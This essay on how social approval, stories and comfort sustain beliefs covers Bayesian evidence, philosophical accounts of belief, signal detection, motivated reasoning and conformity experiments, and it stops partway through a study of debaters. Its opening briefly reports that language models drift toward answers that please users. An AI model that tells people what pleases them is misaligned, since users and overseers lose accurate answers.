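# Non-epistemic supports for beliefs: social approval, stories and feelings in reasoning and oversight

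## What does it mean for a belief to have support other than evidence?

A non-epistemic support for a belief is anything that sustains the belief without bearing on whether it is true. ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge and truth.) The standard example is the approval of friends; others are comfort and the appeal of a good story. Psychologists try to measure how much such supports influence what people think, and philosophers disagree about whether they can ever be good reasons for belief. AI researchers have found the same problem in language models, the systems behind chatbots, and in the people who check their work. The models can drift towards answers that please the user, and the checkers can like an answer for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right.

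Suppose Nora gave up bread in March and now believes that bread was causing her headaches. She has some evidence, since her headaches fell from eight a month to three. But her belief also has three other supports. Her closest friends had already given up bread and were delighted when she joined them. The belief makes a good story, in which she found the answer herself after ten years of doctors who had none. It is also comforting, because a headache that comes from bread is one she can prevent, and it isn't a tumour. These three supports have nothing to do with what bread does to Nora.

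### Belief, credence and evidence

A belief is a state of mind whose purpose is to match the world. Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, contrasts belief with desire. A belief that the pub has good wine succeeds if the pub has good wine, while a desire for good wine succeeds only if some arrives. Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, draws two requirements from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's picture of beliefs as maps that people steer by. A genuine belief changes when the evidence changes, and it guides what the believer does whenever it is relevant. Nora's belief clearly guides what she does, since she waves away the bread basket even when she eats alone, but it is harder to say whether it would change with the evidence.

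Beliefs also vary in strength. A person's credence in a claim is her confidence that it is true, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Nora's credence that bread was the culprit is about 0.9.

Evidence for a claim is anything that is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. How much more likely matters, and Bayes' rule gives the exact effect on credence. The rule is simplest in odds, where a credence of 0.2 becomes odds of 1 to 4:

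odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose 0.2 was a sensible credence before the diet. Suppose a drop like Nora's would follow 80% of the time if bread was the cause and 40% of the time if it wasn't, because headaches come and go and people tend to start diets when their symptoms are worst. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2 and the credence rises to about 0.33. In June she unknowingly eats a dish full of breadcrumbs, finds out the next day, and has no headache. If a headache-free morning had a 30% chance with bread as the cause and a 90% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is one third, the odds fall to 1:6, and the credence should drop to about 0.14.

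Nora's confidence is still 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. On these numbers, the headache record doesn't come close to explaining it. Friends, story and comfort may explain some of the gap, but not necessarily all of it.

That conclusion would be premature, though, because Nora may think that headaches like hers almost never ease by themselves, and put the chance at 5% rather than the 40% used above. Then the first drop alone raises her probability from 0.2 to 0.8. Levy warns that apparent cases of motivated reasoning, in which people handle evidence so as to favour the conclusion they want, are very hard to tell apart from cases in which people reason properly from unusual assumptions. Nora's 5% may itself come from wanting the conclusion. Bayes' rule gives a baseline for what evidence alone would do only once somebody has chosen the numbers that go into it.

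### What keeps a belief going and what justifies it

The word "support" can mean either what causes a belief to persist or what gives grounds for thinking it true.

What sustains a belief can differ from what justifies it. If Nora's friends all went back to sourdough and started teasing her, her confidence might well drop, even though nothing about her headaches had changed. Their approval helped cause her belief but didn't justify it. Suppose she also once kept a careful food diary that fits the bread theory very well, but has never looked at it since. The diary would help justify her belief without helping to sustain it.

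Mixed cases are more common than either. Sullivan-Bissett describes Katie, who believes that her wife is faithful despite strong signs of an affair. Katie has some evidence in her wife's occasional words of love, but no response to the late nights and the phone calls at strange hours. Sullivan-Bissett holds that a rational belief must rest on sufficient evidence and be sensitive to evidence against it, and Katie's belief meets neither requirement. She has some reasons, but they are too weak to be what sustains her belief.

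We can test whether a support justifies a belief by asking whether it would be just as strong if the belief were false. If bread were harmless, Nora's friends would be just as pleased with her, the story would be just as satisfying, and the belief would comfort her just as much for as long as she held it. But the drop in headaches would have been half as likely. In Bayes' terms, support that would be just as strong either way has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 doesn't change them.

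The result of the test depends on the circumstances, not on what the support is called. If Nora's friends were neurologists who would have winced at a bad diagnosis, their approval would carry information about bread, which is why some philosophers count approval as evidence in certain cases. The test doesn't show whether approval is sustaining a belief. To find that out, someone has to vary the approval while holding the evidence fixed and see whether the belief changes.

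### Believing, professing and pretending

All this assumes that Nora believes what she says. People often don't, and a survey that records their words then measures something other than their beliefs.

The clearest demonstration Levy cites is a 2018 experiment by Schaffner and Luks. They showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. The Obama crowd was plainly larger, but 15% of self-described Trump voters picked the Trump photograph. They were probably not reporting what they saw. Levy thinks they were cheering for their side, and a later replication found the same thing.

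Most evidence of this kind is harder to interpret. Studies usually pay some partisans for correct answers and check whether they become more accurate. They do, but they may only be giving the answers they expect the experimenter to pay for. Other respondents give absurd answers for fun. The blogger Scott Alexander joked that about 4% of people will say yes to a question about lizardmen running the world; Levy doubts that the figure is constant and thinks it is far higher for some questions and samples. Many people also had no view until the pollster asked, so their answers don't report an existing belief, even when they are sincere. Someone who has never heard the claim that Hillary Clinton gave uranium to Russia, for example, may answer from a general sense of whether she would do such a thing.

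Pretending is different again, because a person can be absorbed in it without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, Van Leeuwen (2014) draws on a 1996 experiment in which adults held a pretend picnic with children, using a lump of Playdough as a cookie. When an adult took a real bite out of it, the children were startled. They had been treating the lump as a cookie while believing all along that it was Playdough.

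Levy thinks some adults lose this double awareness and mistake their own imaginative play for belief. He calls such play a "shmelief". The most common example is Pizzagate, the theory that leading Democrats were abusing children in the basement of a Washington pizza restaurant. One man went there with a rifle to free them. But Westra recounts in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* that the great majority of those who professed the theory shared it with each other and left bad reviews on the restaurant's Google page, which is not how we would expect people to act if they believed children were being held there.

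According to Levy, a shmelief can survive a moment's honest reflection because it usually has a real belief at its core. Someone who wonders whether she truly believes that a vaccine was designed to kill people will recall that drug companies have manipulated trials and make a great deal of money from vaccines. She does believe that, with some reason, and it reassures her enough that she returns to the more exciting claim.

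### One kind of state or two?

Besides insincere answers and fantasies they get lost in during play, people have many attitudes that they hold sincerely, for years, as part of who they are, most obviously religious and political convictions. People have disputed for over a decade whether these are beliefs in the same sense as Nora's belief about what is in her fridge.

Van Leeuwen says no. On his account plain factual belief has three marks:

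- It operates in every setting where it is relevant. A man who knows that Napoleon was French can use the fact in an exam, in a game or to win a discount on a pizza, whereas a man who is imagining that he is Napoleon doesn't give that name to the pizza shop.
- It supplies the background for other kinds of thinking. People who imagine Michelangelo's *David* toppling off a boat go on to imagine it sinking, because they believe that marble sinks. Nobody ends up believing that the statue is on the seabed.
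- It gives way to contrary evidence whether the believer likes it or not, as the belief that a bicycle is in the garage does after one look at the empty garage.

Van Leeuwen argues that many religious attitudes lack these marks. Anthropologists who worked with the Vezo of Madagascar found that people treated the ancestors as real when building tombs or interpreting dreams, but spoke of death as annihilation in other contexts. A study of people leaving cults found that in 71% of cases the final stage of doubt began more with a clash of values, such as a guru behaving badly, than with any awkward fact. Van Leeuwen calls this separate attitude "religious credence", which is unrelated to credence in the sense of a numerical degree of belief. People can hold this attitude toward secular claims too. A student who has misread a textbook and a committed Maoist may both say that Mao's policies caused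 no famine, but only the student will change their mind after rereading the textbook.

Others, such as Porot and Mandelbaum in *Belief*, think that one kind of state is enough if several mechanisms act on it. On their view, people accept more or less whatever they take in, and reject it only with effort. Most beliefs then follow the evidence, so someone who is told that the Nile is longer than the Amazon readily gives up the old belief. But beliefs central to a person's self-image are protected by what they call the psychological immune system, which rejects threatening information. The Maoist's belief would then be an ordinary one that this system protects. Mandelbaum had already used the idea of such a system in *Troubles with Bayesianism* to argue that people don't acquire and revise beliefs as Bayes' rule would require.

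Levy also defends ordinary belief, but on other grounds. He argues that much of the odd behaviour comes from what people believe rather than how they believe it. The doctrine that God is three persons in one gives a layperson very little to act on. The theory of evolution also gives most people little to act on, and someone can sincerely accept it and still talk as though viruses plan ahead. Christians in one study gave more to charity on Sundays, but Levy takes this to show only that a complicated belief needs a reminder before it affects conduct. Van Leeuwen originally counted dependence on a special authority as a mark of religious credence. Levy replied that beliefs about one's own X-rays depend on authority too, and according to Levy, Van Leeuwen has since dropped that mark.

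Levy and Van Leeuwen have not always argued about evidence. In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, Levy surveyed data meant to show that sensitivity to context is not special to religion, and Van Leeuwen answered in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation* that Levy had misdescribed factual belief. The deeper problem is that both accept roughly the same observations and each can explain them. Levy's appeal to the content of beliefs works well for the Trinity but badly for Pizzagate, where it is clear what a believer ought to do. He concedes this and needs shmeliefs to deal with it, so his position is more mixed than a division into two camps suggests.

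Westra leaves the question open and looks at how people treat one another's beliefs. He compares Sally, a character in a well-known test for young children who wrongly thinks her marble is still in her basket, with George, a follower of the QAnon conspiracy theory who told a television interviewer in 2021 that Donald Trump was still president. If Sally goes straight to the box where the marble really is, onlookers will just revise their guess about what she thought. If George admits that Joe Biden is president, his fellow followers will accuse him of disloyalty and may throw him out. Westra calls George's belief symbolic because people express it, and police it in each other, as a sign of who belongs. He adds that a "strongly held" belief can be one that a person is confident in or one that matters to them. Westra is extremely confident that Toronto is in Canada, but his identity doesn't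 depend on it. A symbolic belief matters enormously to the person who has it, who may privately doubt it.

Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, tested whether ordinary people distinguish beliefs that follow evidence from beliefs that serve other ends, even when the content is the same. In one story, Adam hears a rumour that his friend John stole from a charity, and doesn't accept it. Some participants read that the rumour doesn't fit what Adam knows of John and that strong evidence would change his mind. Others read that Adam wants to be loyal, and that accepting even strong evidence would feel like wronging his friend. Three other pairs of stories replaced loyalty with religious faith, a teacher's moral commitment to seeing potential in her students, or a woman's wish to be true to herself. Across all four pairs and 383 participants,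 the odds of choosing "believes" over "thinks" were about 2.4 times as high when the belief served one of these ends, and the odds of saying that the character "decided to believe" the claim were about 2.7 times as high. The two versions did not differ significantly in how certain participants thought the characters were.

In a further study, Vesga and colleagues found that these ways of speaking also changed what people expected a believer to do. They compared actions that benefit the believer only if the belief is true, such as an anonymous $1,000 bet on a football team, with actions that send a signal whether or not it is true, such as a Facebook post about the team. The stories in the first study spelled out how each character would respond to evidence, which gave participants a strong hint. The findings also concern the beliefs that people attribute to others. They make Van Leeuwen's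 view of believers' own minds somewhat more plausible, as the researchers say, but don't establish it.

The dispute affects how to describe a belief sustained by approval. If Van Leeuwen is right, many such attitudes serve to win approval rather than to track the truth. If Mandelbaum or Levy is right, approval can interfere with an ordinary belief that should respond to evidence. Either way, an anonymous bet is a better guide than a Facebook post to what someone takes to be true.

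### Sensitivity and criterion

Nora's case involves a single belief, but referees, jurors and fact-checkers judge many claims. Approval or comfort can make them worse at telling true claims from false ones, or it can make them more willing to accept any claim, true or false. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception and memory, measures these two effects separately.

It needs two figures: the hit rate, which is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of false claims that the judge accepts. The theory pictures each claim as producing some inner impression of truth. Impressions from true claims and from false ones form two bell curves of equal width that partly overlap, and the judge accepts whatever falls above a cutoff. Writing z for the function that turns a proportion into a distance along a standard bell curve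 (so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1), the two measures are:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The first, d', is sensitivity, the distance between the two curves. The second, c, is the criterion, the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means a tendency to answer yes.

Suppose a fact-checker accepts 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones. Then her employer starts praising her whenever she passes an article, and she begins to accept 93% of true claims and 31% of false ones. Her sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell true claims from false ones, has hardly changed, but she has lowered her cutoff for accepting a claim. Someone who looked only at her hit rate would mistake this for an improvement. A colleague who started at the same rates but is simply tired might go to 69% and 31% instead,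 losing sensitivity without becoming more inclined to accept or reject claims.

| Fact-checker | Accepts true claims | Accepts false claims | d' | c | A yes multiplies the odds by | A no multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the praise | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0 | 5.3 | 0.19 |
| After the praise | 93% | 31% | 1.97 | −0.49 | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| Tired colleague | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.45 |

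The last two columns apply Bayes' rule to the verdicts. Praise has made the first fact-checker's "yes" weaker evidence than it was, because she now says yes to nearly a third of the false claims. Her "no" has become stronger evidence, because she so rarely says it. The tired colleague's "yes" and "no" are both weaker evidence.

A low cutoff is sometimes right. A nurse who screens for a dangerous but treatable disease should use one because a missed case does far more harm than a second test. Anyone who knows that most incoming claims are true should also use one. But the fact-checker's cutoff moved even though her employer changed neither the harm an error would do nor the share of claims that were true.

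## How could approval or comfort change what someone believes?

People can't believe something just because believing it would benefit them. In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi imagines an offer of a billion dollars to anyone who sincerely comes to believe that the earth is flat, with a mind-reading machine to check. Most of us would be unable to form the belief. Similarly, Nora couldn't have decided in March to be sure about bread because her friends would like her better for it. If their approval did raise her confidence, it must have done so by affecting what she looked up, what she scrutinized, what she remembered and when she decided she had seen enough.

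### How a wish gets into the reasoning

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) is still psychologists' starting point for explaining how motives can indirectly change beliefs. It distinguishes accuracy goals, where someone wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where she wants a particular answer. According to Kunda, even someone with a directional goal tries to be reasonable, and accepts the conclusion she wants only if she can find a case for it that would convince a neutral observer. But she doesn't notice that her wish has influenced which memories and rules of thumb came to mind, and that a different wish would have brought up others.

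Kunda suggests that a wish may affect only which question someone asks. Nora hopes that bread is the culprit, so she asks "Was it bread?" and then looks mostly for cases that fit, as people usually do when they test an idea. Snyder and Cantor showed this habit in 1979. Participants read a long account of someone's behaviour and, days later, judged whether that person would suit a particular job. Those considering an extravert's job recalled more outgoing behaviour, those considering an introvert's job recalled more reserved behaviour, and each group thought the person better suited to the job it was considering. None of them had any obvious stake in the answer. In the same way, Nora would go to a forum about bread and headaches rather than one about sleep and headaches, and would find plenty of people there who agreed with her.

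The same influence can also affect memory. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong persuaded some people that introversion is desirable and others that extraversion is. When asked to recall their own behaviour, the people who had come to favour introversion thought of shy moments first and recalled more of them. In another experiment, people led to favour introversion also recalled such moments faster. But extraverts in these studies still rated themselves as much more outgoing than introverts did, whichever trait they had come to favour.

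Wishes also affect how hard people look for faults. In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the risk wasn't serious. To learn how people arrive at such doubts, Sherman and Kunda gave people a detailed report of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. In some copies caffeine made the disease worse, which heavy consumers had reason to dislike, and in others it held the disease back, which light consumers had reason to dislike. Those who disliked the result named fewer strengths in the study's methods and thought less of everything from the sample size to the prestige of the institution. They could still tell the strong parts of the study from the weak parts, but they gave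 the strong parts less credit.

Approval or comfort can also affect when someone stops searching. Kruglanski and his colleagues use "freezing" for the point at which someone stops generating alternatives and settles on an answer. Nora might stop after one article that supports her view, but after a hostile one go on to ask whether the method was faulty, the researcher incompetent or the results weak. If she gave every article its proper weight, including the ones she disliked, stopping early would not change her average credence over many such searches. She would often finish a little higher than she began and occasionally a lot lower. Her searching raises her credence on average only if she also dismisses or forgets the hostile articles, so these routes do most of their harm in combination.

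To believe what they want to believe, people need some material from which to build a case. In several studies, people rated a stranger as more likeable if they expected to interact with that person, such as in a discussion or on a date. Omoto and Borgida failed to find this effect among white men who expected to date a white woman. Kunda thinks this is because the men knew almost nothing about her beyond things like her taste in food and colours, so they had nothing from which to build a case for liking her more. In 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith got people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable and exciting. Those people later rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, up from a starting point of about −0.45 but still far less positive than their descriptions.

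The Festinger experiment belongs to research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they have acted against their own beliefs or made fools of themselves. This research gives the best evidence that a feeling helps change beliefs. When Cooper, Zanna and Taves gave participants a tranquilliser, the usual change of attitude didn't happen. The change was also smaller when participants could blame their unease on something else, such as a pill. Kunda treats the unease as a sign to a person that something is worrying her, which leads her to look for reasons why it might not be so. Nora's dread of a tumour could start such a search even if no friends were involved.

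Caring more about being right sometimes helps. People who expect to justify their judgements to others rely less on first impressions and stereotypes, though Tetlock found that this works only if they know they will have to do so before they see the evidence. Simply asking people to be objective often fails. Lord, Lepper and Preston found that such an appeal did not stop people from being harsher on studies they disagreed with, but that the bias went away when people considered how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. Kunda suspects that wanting to be accurate can make bias worse in someone who also wants a particular conclusion, because thinking harder can help them find a better justification for it, but nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote.

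She also admitted that the case for biased memory search was "by no means ironclad". Much of the evidence is indirect. Researchers saw that people's conclusions shifted towards what they wanted to believe, but only as far as their existing knowledge allowed, and inferred that people must have consulted only some of that knowledge.

### When the reward comes from other people

Kunda's coffee drinkers wanted to be healthy, but the philosopher Dan Williams thinks wishes about other people are more important. In *Socially adaptive belief* he defends the hypothesis that people sometimes form beliefs because they unconsciously expect others to treat them better for holding them. Other people often reward beliefs that have no good grounds and punish reasonable ones.

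In Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), Williams describes two sorts of belief that bring social rewards. People gain from spreading the first sort, such as a flattering view of their own talents or of their group's history, and they tend to fall for their own propaganda. The second sort displays a trait or a loyalty, so holding such a belief is a bit like wearing a team's colours. Williams seems to go too far in saying that the older tradition, in which self-deception protects a person's self-image or calms her fears, is largely mistaken. It is hard to see what audience a woman would please by finding fault with a study of caffeine, and the tranquilliser result suggests that unease matters in its own right.

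Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, a write-up of an interview, addresses two objections to the social explanation. One is that nobody can see a belief, whereas a lion's roar can advertise its size because other lions hear it. Williams replies that people infer each other's beliefs from what they say and do, and that this is usually good enough. Nora's friends, for example, can infer her belief from months of watching her refuse bread.

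The harder objection is that people can fake belief. If the friends respond only to what Nora says and does, she could say the right things, skip the bread at dinner and keep her own opinion. Williams accepts that people often do this, but points out that deception is an ongoing burden, because a liar has to remember what she has told to whom and may feel like a fraud. Joshi adds the strain of always checking who is in the room, and argues that people can usually tell whether someone believes what they say. The reply to the objection depends heavily on that last claim, and the argument for it is mainly evolutionary. Our ancestors lived in small groups that depended on cooperation, so spotting liars would have been very useful. If people are in fact poor at spotting them, pretending is easier and there is less reason to expect sincere belief.

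In a related account, the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves mainly to deceive others better. According to *Is self-deception an effective non-cooperative strategy?* (2017), this explains only some cases. Instead of being outright deluded, a person may be in a conflicted state in which she doesn't fully believe her own story, and the paper argues that this possibility deserves attention.

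The calculation depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as on pretence. Joshi expects socially adaptive beliefs where a mistake does the individual almost no harm, other people care a great deal about what she thinks, and the evidence is too complicated to check easily. His example is Susan, who thinks climate change is bunk. If many people share her error, the result could be disastrous, for her as well. But her own vote will almost certainly not change any policy, so her own error does her almost no harm, and she could lose her friends if she accepted climate change. She has more reason to be careful about the price of a car or where to walk alone at night. Nora falls somewhere in between. If bread isn't the cause, she is giving up toast for nothing and may be putting off a visit to a neurologist.

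Kevin Simler's 2016 essay *Crony Beliefs*, published on Melting Asphalt, presents much the same idea for a general audience. Simler compares beliefs to employees. A property firm in a corrupt town hires the mayor's nephew, who is useless at his job, because the firm needs building permits. He looks like an ordinary analyst, except that nobody checks his work or fires him. In Simler's terms, people keep "merit beliefs" because they guide action and "crony beliefs" because they make a good impression. Most beliefs do some of both, and a crony belief can be true.

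Simler suggests identifying a crony belief by how its holder treats it. A parent who has the wrong start time for the children's football match is grateful when a neighbour corrects it. But people who feel proud of a belief, like to show it off, won't bet on it and get angry when someone questions it probably hold it for reasons other than its accuracy. Anger is the least convincing of these signs. A mother whose relatives keep saying that her son's nut allergy is imaginary will be furious, and she may have excellent medical evidence for her belief. Reluctance to bet is a better sign, since a bet pays only if the belief is true. Simler also suggests that social incentives are the root of all our biggest thinking errors, but admits to having little confidence in this.

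### A worked model

Economists can describe this by letting a belief have value in itself as well as through the decisions it leads to. Joshi cites the economists Bénabou and Tirole for the conclusion that people who maximise their own utility will then believe what their social incentives favour, whether or not it is true. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off.

Omar's friends are all convinced that a new tram line will ruin the shops in their town. The evidence supports a credence of p, and Omar ends up with a credence of q. His friends reward him in proportion to his conviction, at a rate s, and L measures what error costs him. He does best at the q that maximises

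s × q − L × (q − p)²

The squared term isn't arbitrary. Suppose Omar pays L times the square of the gap between his credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the tram ruins the shops and 0 if it doesn't. His expected payment is then L × (q − p)² plus an amount that doesn't depend on q, so q = p is the cheapest credence to have. To find the maximum, set the slope s − 2L(q − p) to zero, which gives

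q = p + s/(2L)

Suppose p is 0.30 and s is 0.2. If Omar has an opinion about the tram but no decision that depends on it, L might be 0.5, which makes q 0.50. His friends have then moved him as far as would evidence that is 2.3 times as likely if the tram will ruin the shops as if it won't. If he owns a shop on the route and has to decide whether to renew the lease, L might be 2, which makes q only 0.35.

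So the model predicts that approval distorts beliefs most where mistakes matter least, which fits Joshi's account of Susan. The distortion s/(2L) doesn't depend on p, so if new evidence lowers p by 0.1, Omar's credence also falls by 0.1. He responds to the evidence exactly as he should but is still too confident. The threatened readers in the caffeine study behaved roughly this way. So even when a person changes her mind in response to evidence, part of her confidence may still come from her friends' approval.

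The model doesn't explain how Omar gets from 0.30 to 0.50, and he could hardly stay at 0.50 if he knew that the evidence supported 0.30. At best, it describes where the unconscious routes lead. It also doesn't explain why the billion dollars fails. A mistake about the shape of the earth would do most people little harm, so a large enough s should push q all the way to 1. This doesn't happen because people can talk themselves only into beliefs for which they can find plausible reasons, a limit Williams calls the rationalisation constraint in the Hear This Idea interview. A better model would cap the distortion at whatever Omar can justify to himself, and the cap would be higher when the evidence is messy.

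It also leaves out pretence. If Omar could profess total certainty and privately stay at 0.30, he would get the full 0.20 in approval from his friends and lose nothing through error. Sincerely believing at 0.50 gets him 0.10 in approval minus 0.02 in expected error, or 0.08. He should therefore pretend unless the drawbacks of pretending outweigh the extra 0.12. But he can't comfort himself with a belief he is only pretending to hold.

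*Belief Formation in the Social Context* (Rigoli, 2022) presents a fuller model in which a person chooses between whole hypotheses instead of adjusting a number. The person judges how probable each hypothesis is from prior beliefs and new evidence, then weighs the consequences of accepting or rejecting it, both if it is true and if it is false. Suppose rejecting a true hypothesis would be three times as bad as accepting a false one. Accepting is then the better choice at any probability above 0.25. This cutoff is low for the same reason as the nurse's, but here the consequences can include losing wages or friendships. Rigoli's main example is landowners in the American South before the Civil War. Those who owned slaves had more to gain from accepting racist claims than those who didn't, so they were more likely to believe them on the same evidence.

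In Rigoli's model, one group can change another's beliefs by telling it things, changing what it experiences, or changing its incentives. In one example, employers insist, on poor evidence, that the economy needs a pay cut, and threaten to fire anyone who protests. Rigoli thinks the workers may end up believing this. Perhaps they will, but the threat alone gives them a reason only to keep quiet. The model combines accepting a hypothesis with acting on it, as when the landowner accepts racism and supports slavery. To explain why the workers would come to believe the claim, we still need the burdens of pretending or one of Kunda's routes.

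### Accounts that do without the wish

Perhaps people who hold odd beliefs are mostly doing their best. Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer point out in *Toward A Cognitive Science Of Beliefs* that even a mind that cared only about truth would hold plenty of false beliefs. It has to work quickly, and a method strict enough to keep out every error would leave it with hardly any beliefs. Testing 138 independent claims for consistency, one line of a truth table at a time, would take twenty billion years even if each line took only as long as light needs to cross a proton. So it isn't very surprising when someone fails to notice that two of her opinions conflict.

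Prior knowledge is the more serious rival explanation. Levy warns that proper reasoning from unusual assumptions can look like motivated reasoning, and this applies to many classic experiments. In two studies from the 1980s, students took a test for an enzyme deficiency that the researchers had made up. Those who tested positive thought the test less accurate and the condition less serious than those who tested negative. A student who has always been healthy has some reason to doubt a test that finds something wrong with her, so what looks like wishful thinking may come from prior knowledge. Sommer and colleagues cite Kunda as suggesting that expectations rather than motives direct the reasoning. Kunda did consider that a wish might only prompt people to ask the question, and that expectations might work through the same process as motives, but she concluded that what people want affects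 what they believe.

A more surprising rival explanation is rational polarisation. Normally a reasonable person can't expect an inquiry to move her belief in a particular direction on average, because if she could, she should have moved it already. Ambiguous evidence may be an exception. Suppose there is an even chance that a study of the tram contains a serious flaw, and that a careful reader finds such a flaw half the time if it is there. A quarter of the time she finds one and becomes certain. The rest of the time she finds nothing, and her credence in a flaw should drop to one third. Her average credence is then 0.5, the same as before she read the study. But finding nothing is hard to interpret if she doesn't know how good she is at finding flaws. If she cautiously lowers her credence only to 0.4, her average rises to 0.55. If two people each examine a study on a different side of the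 question, perhaps because each checks the result that surprised her more, their beliefs will tend to diverge although both want only the truth. Whether this is rational depends on whether such caution is reasonable. A critic would say that once the reader can foresee the drift, she ought to correct for it. A defender would say that she can't do so without knowing how good her search was.

To separate these accounts, a researcher has to assign people's wishes at random, as Klein and Kunda did in 1989. Their participants were about to play a history quiz and watched another player get a perfect score. Some expected this player to be their partner and others their opponent. The future partners rated the player as better at history, while the future opponents thought that the average student would do well too and that luck played a larger part. Because of the random assignment, the two groups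 had the same prior knowledge on average, and limited brainpower would have affected both equally, so the difference is hard to explain without their wishes. The future opponents still rated the player as above average, though.

The same design would work for approval. Researchers could take people with no view about the tram and assign them by coin toss to a team that fears it or a team that welcomes it. They would make clear that nobody on either team has seen any data, so that the team's opinion isn't evidence. Everyone would get the same reports and place a private bet on the outcome, so that pretending gains them nothing. If the teams bet differently, approval has changed what people believe; otherwise it has changed at most what they say. Raising the stakes of the bet from the start should narrow any gap between the teams, as a larger L does in the model.

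A further version would make everyone check the same reports for the same flaws. If the gap then disappeared, that would mean the reward had changed people's beliefs by changing how they searched, as both Kunda's simplest account and rational polarisation predict. Telling people how often their searches miss a flaw would help distinguish the two accounts, because it would remove the ambiguity but leave the wish in place.

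## What do experiments show about approval and group loyalty?

The most famous experiments on group pressure had neither of the tram experiment's safeguards. People answered in public and could treat the group's opinion as evidence. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated each student among several helpers who posed as fellow participants. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was the same length as another line. On some trials the helpers all named the same wrong line, most of them before the student answered. The 123 students gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those trials.

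Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited on a Swiss university campus, each seated among five helpers. The helpers gave wrong answers on six of the ten trials. Participants who earned nothing for accuracy still answered correctly on most of those six trials. They made errors on 33% of them, ranging from 10% on one trial to 47% on another, and made almost no errors when the helpers were right. Other participants earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of 20 francs for turning up. This small payment cut the error rate by about a quarter, to 25%.

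### Fitting in and trusting the others

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for going along with a group. A person may want to meet other people's expectations, which they called normative influence, or may take what others say as evidence about the world, which they called informational influence.

Informational influence can be reasonable, even with Asch's lines. Suppose a student looks at the lines and is 99% confident that the answer is line 2 rather than line 3. She assumes that the others judge independently and that each is right 95% of the time. Each person is then 19 times as likely to say "line 3" if line 3 is correct as if line 2 is. If two people say "line 3", her confidence in line 2 should fall to about 22%. She might suspect that the others are copying each other, in which case five matching answers would be little better evidence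 than one.

A group can lead someone to say what it says (public compliance) or to believe it (private acceptance). Someone who only wants to avoid looking odd needs only to comply, while someone who trusts the group will usually accept its answer. But if Williams is right that people sometimes come to believe things because others will treat them better for it, normative influence can produce private acceptance too.

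An obvious way to test whether people conform to avoid embarrassment is to let some participants answer in private. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out that the helpers usually still answer aloud, so these participants can tell that the experimenter is treating them differently, which may affect their answers for reasons unrelated to embarrassment. In 1955 Richard Crutchfield avoided this problem by having people answer anonymously. Franzen and Mader recount that 58% of the 50 people who faced a group in favour agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19% of the 40 who answered alone. The samples were small, but a wish to avoid embarrassment in front of the group can hardly explain such a large difference.

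The distinction between fitting in and trusting others also helps explain why payment reduces conformity in some experiments and increases it in others. In a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues, 90 people did eyewitness tasks alongside two helpers who gave wrong answers. A chance of winning $20 for accuracy halved conformity to 15% when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 people online the most popular answer to each of several trivia questions, and payment made them agree with it more often. Franzen and Mader call the evidence inconclusive and think their own result casts doubt on the studies in which payment increased conformity. But these results may be compatible, because payment gives people a reason to ignore a group they think is wrong and to follow one that probably knows better. The most popular answer to a trivia question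 is a good clue to the correct one, whereas a stranger's opinion is usually little help in judging a line in plain sight.

Franzen and Mader also asked political questions, and the helpers all answered yes in front of some participants and no in front of others. When the helpers said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the helpers said no. The average difference across five such questions was 38 percentage points. This is a huge effect on what people say in front of strangers, on questions they may rarely have thought about, but the effect on what they believe may be much smaller. A questionnaire measuring the need for approval did not predict who would conform when judging lines, except slightly among women. That is a little surprising if the errors came mainly from wanting to be liked, though ten questions may measure the trait badly.

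In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, a study of 58 people, Mallinson and Hatemi had some participants discuss a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. Afterwards, 38% of them had changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information that contradicted theirs. Discussion puts pressure on people, but it also gives them arguments they hadn't heard, so conformity can't explain all of the 30-point difference. The same paper cites work by Levitan and Verhulst in which political attitudes stayed changed after people had met a group that unanimously disagreed with them. That looks more like acceptance than compliance, since the group was no longer present.

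### Arguing for a side drawn by lot

Debating competitions come much closer to the tram experiment, because the organisers randomly assign debaters to sides. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Debaters learned their topic and side, prepared for 15 minutes without looking anything up, and took the survey just before they spoke. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

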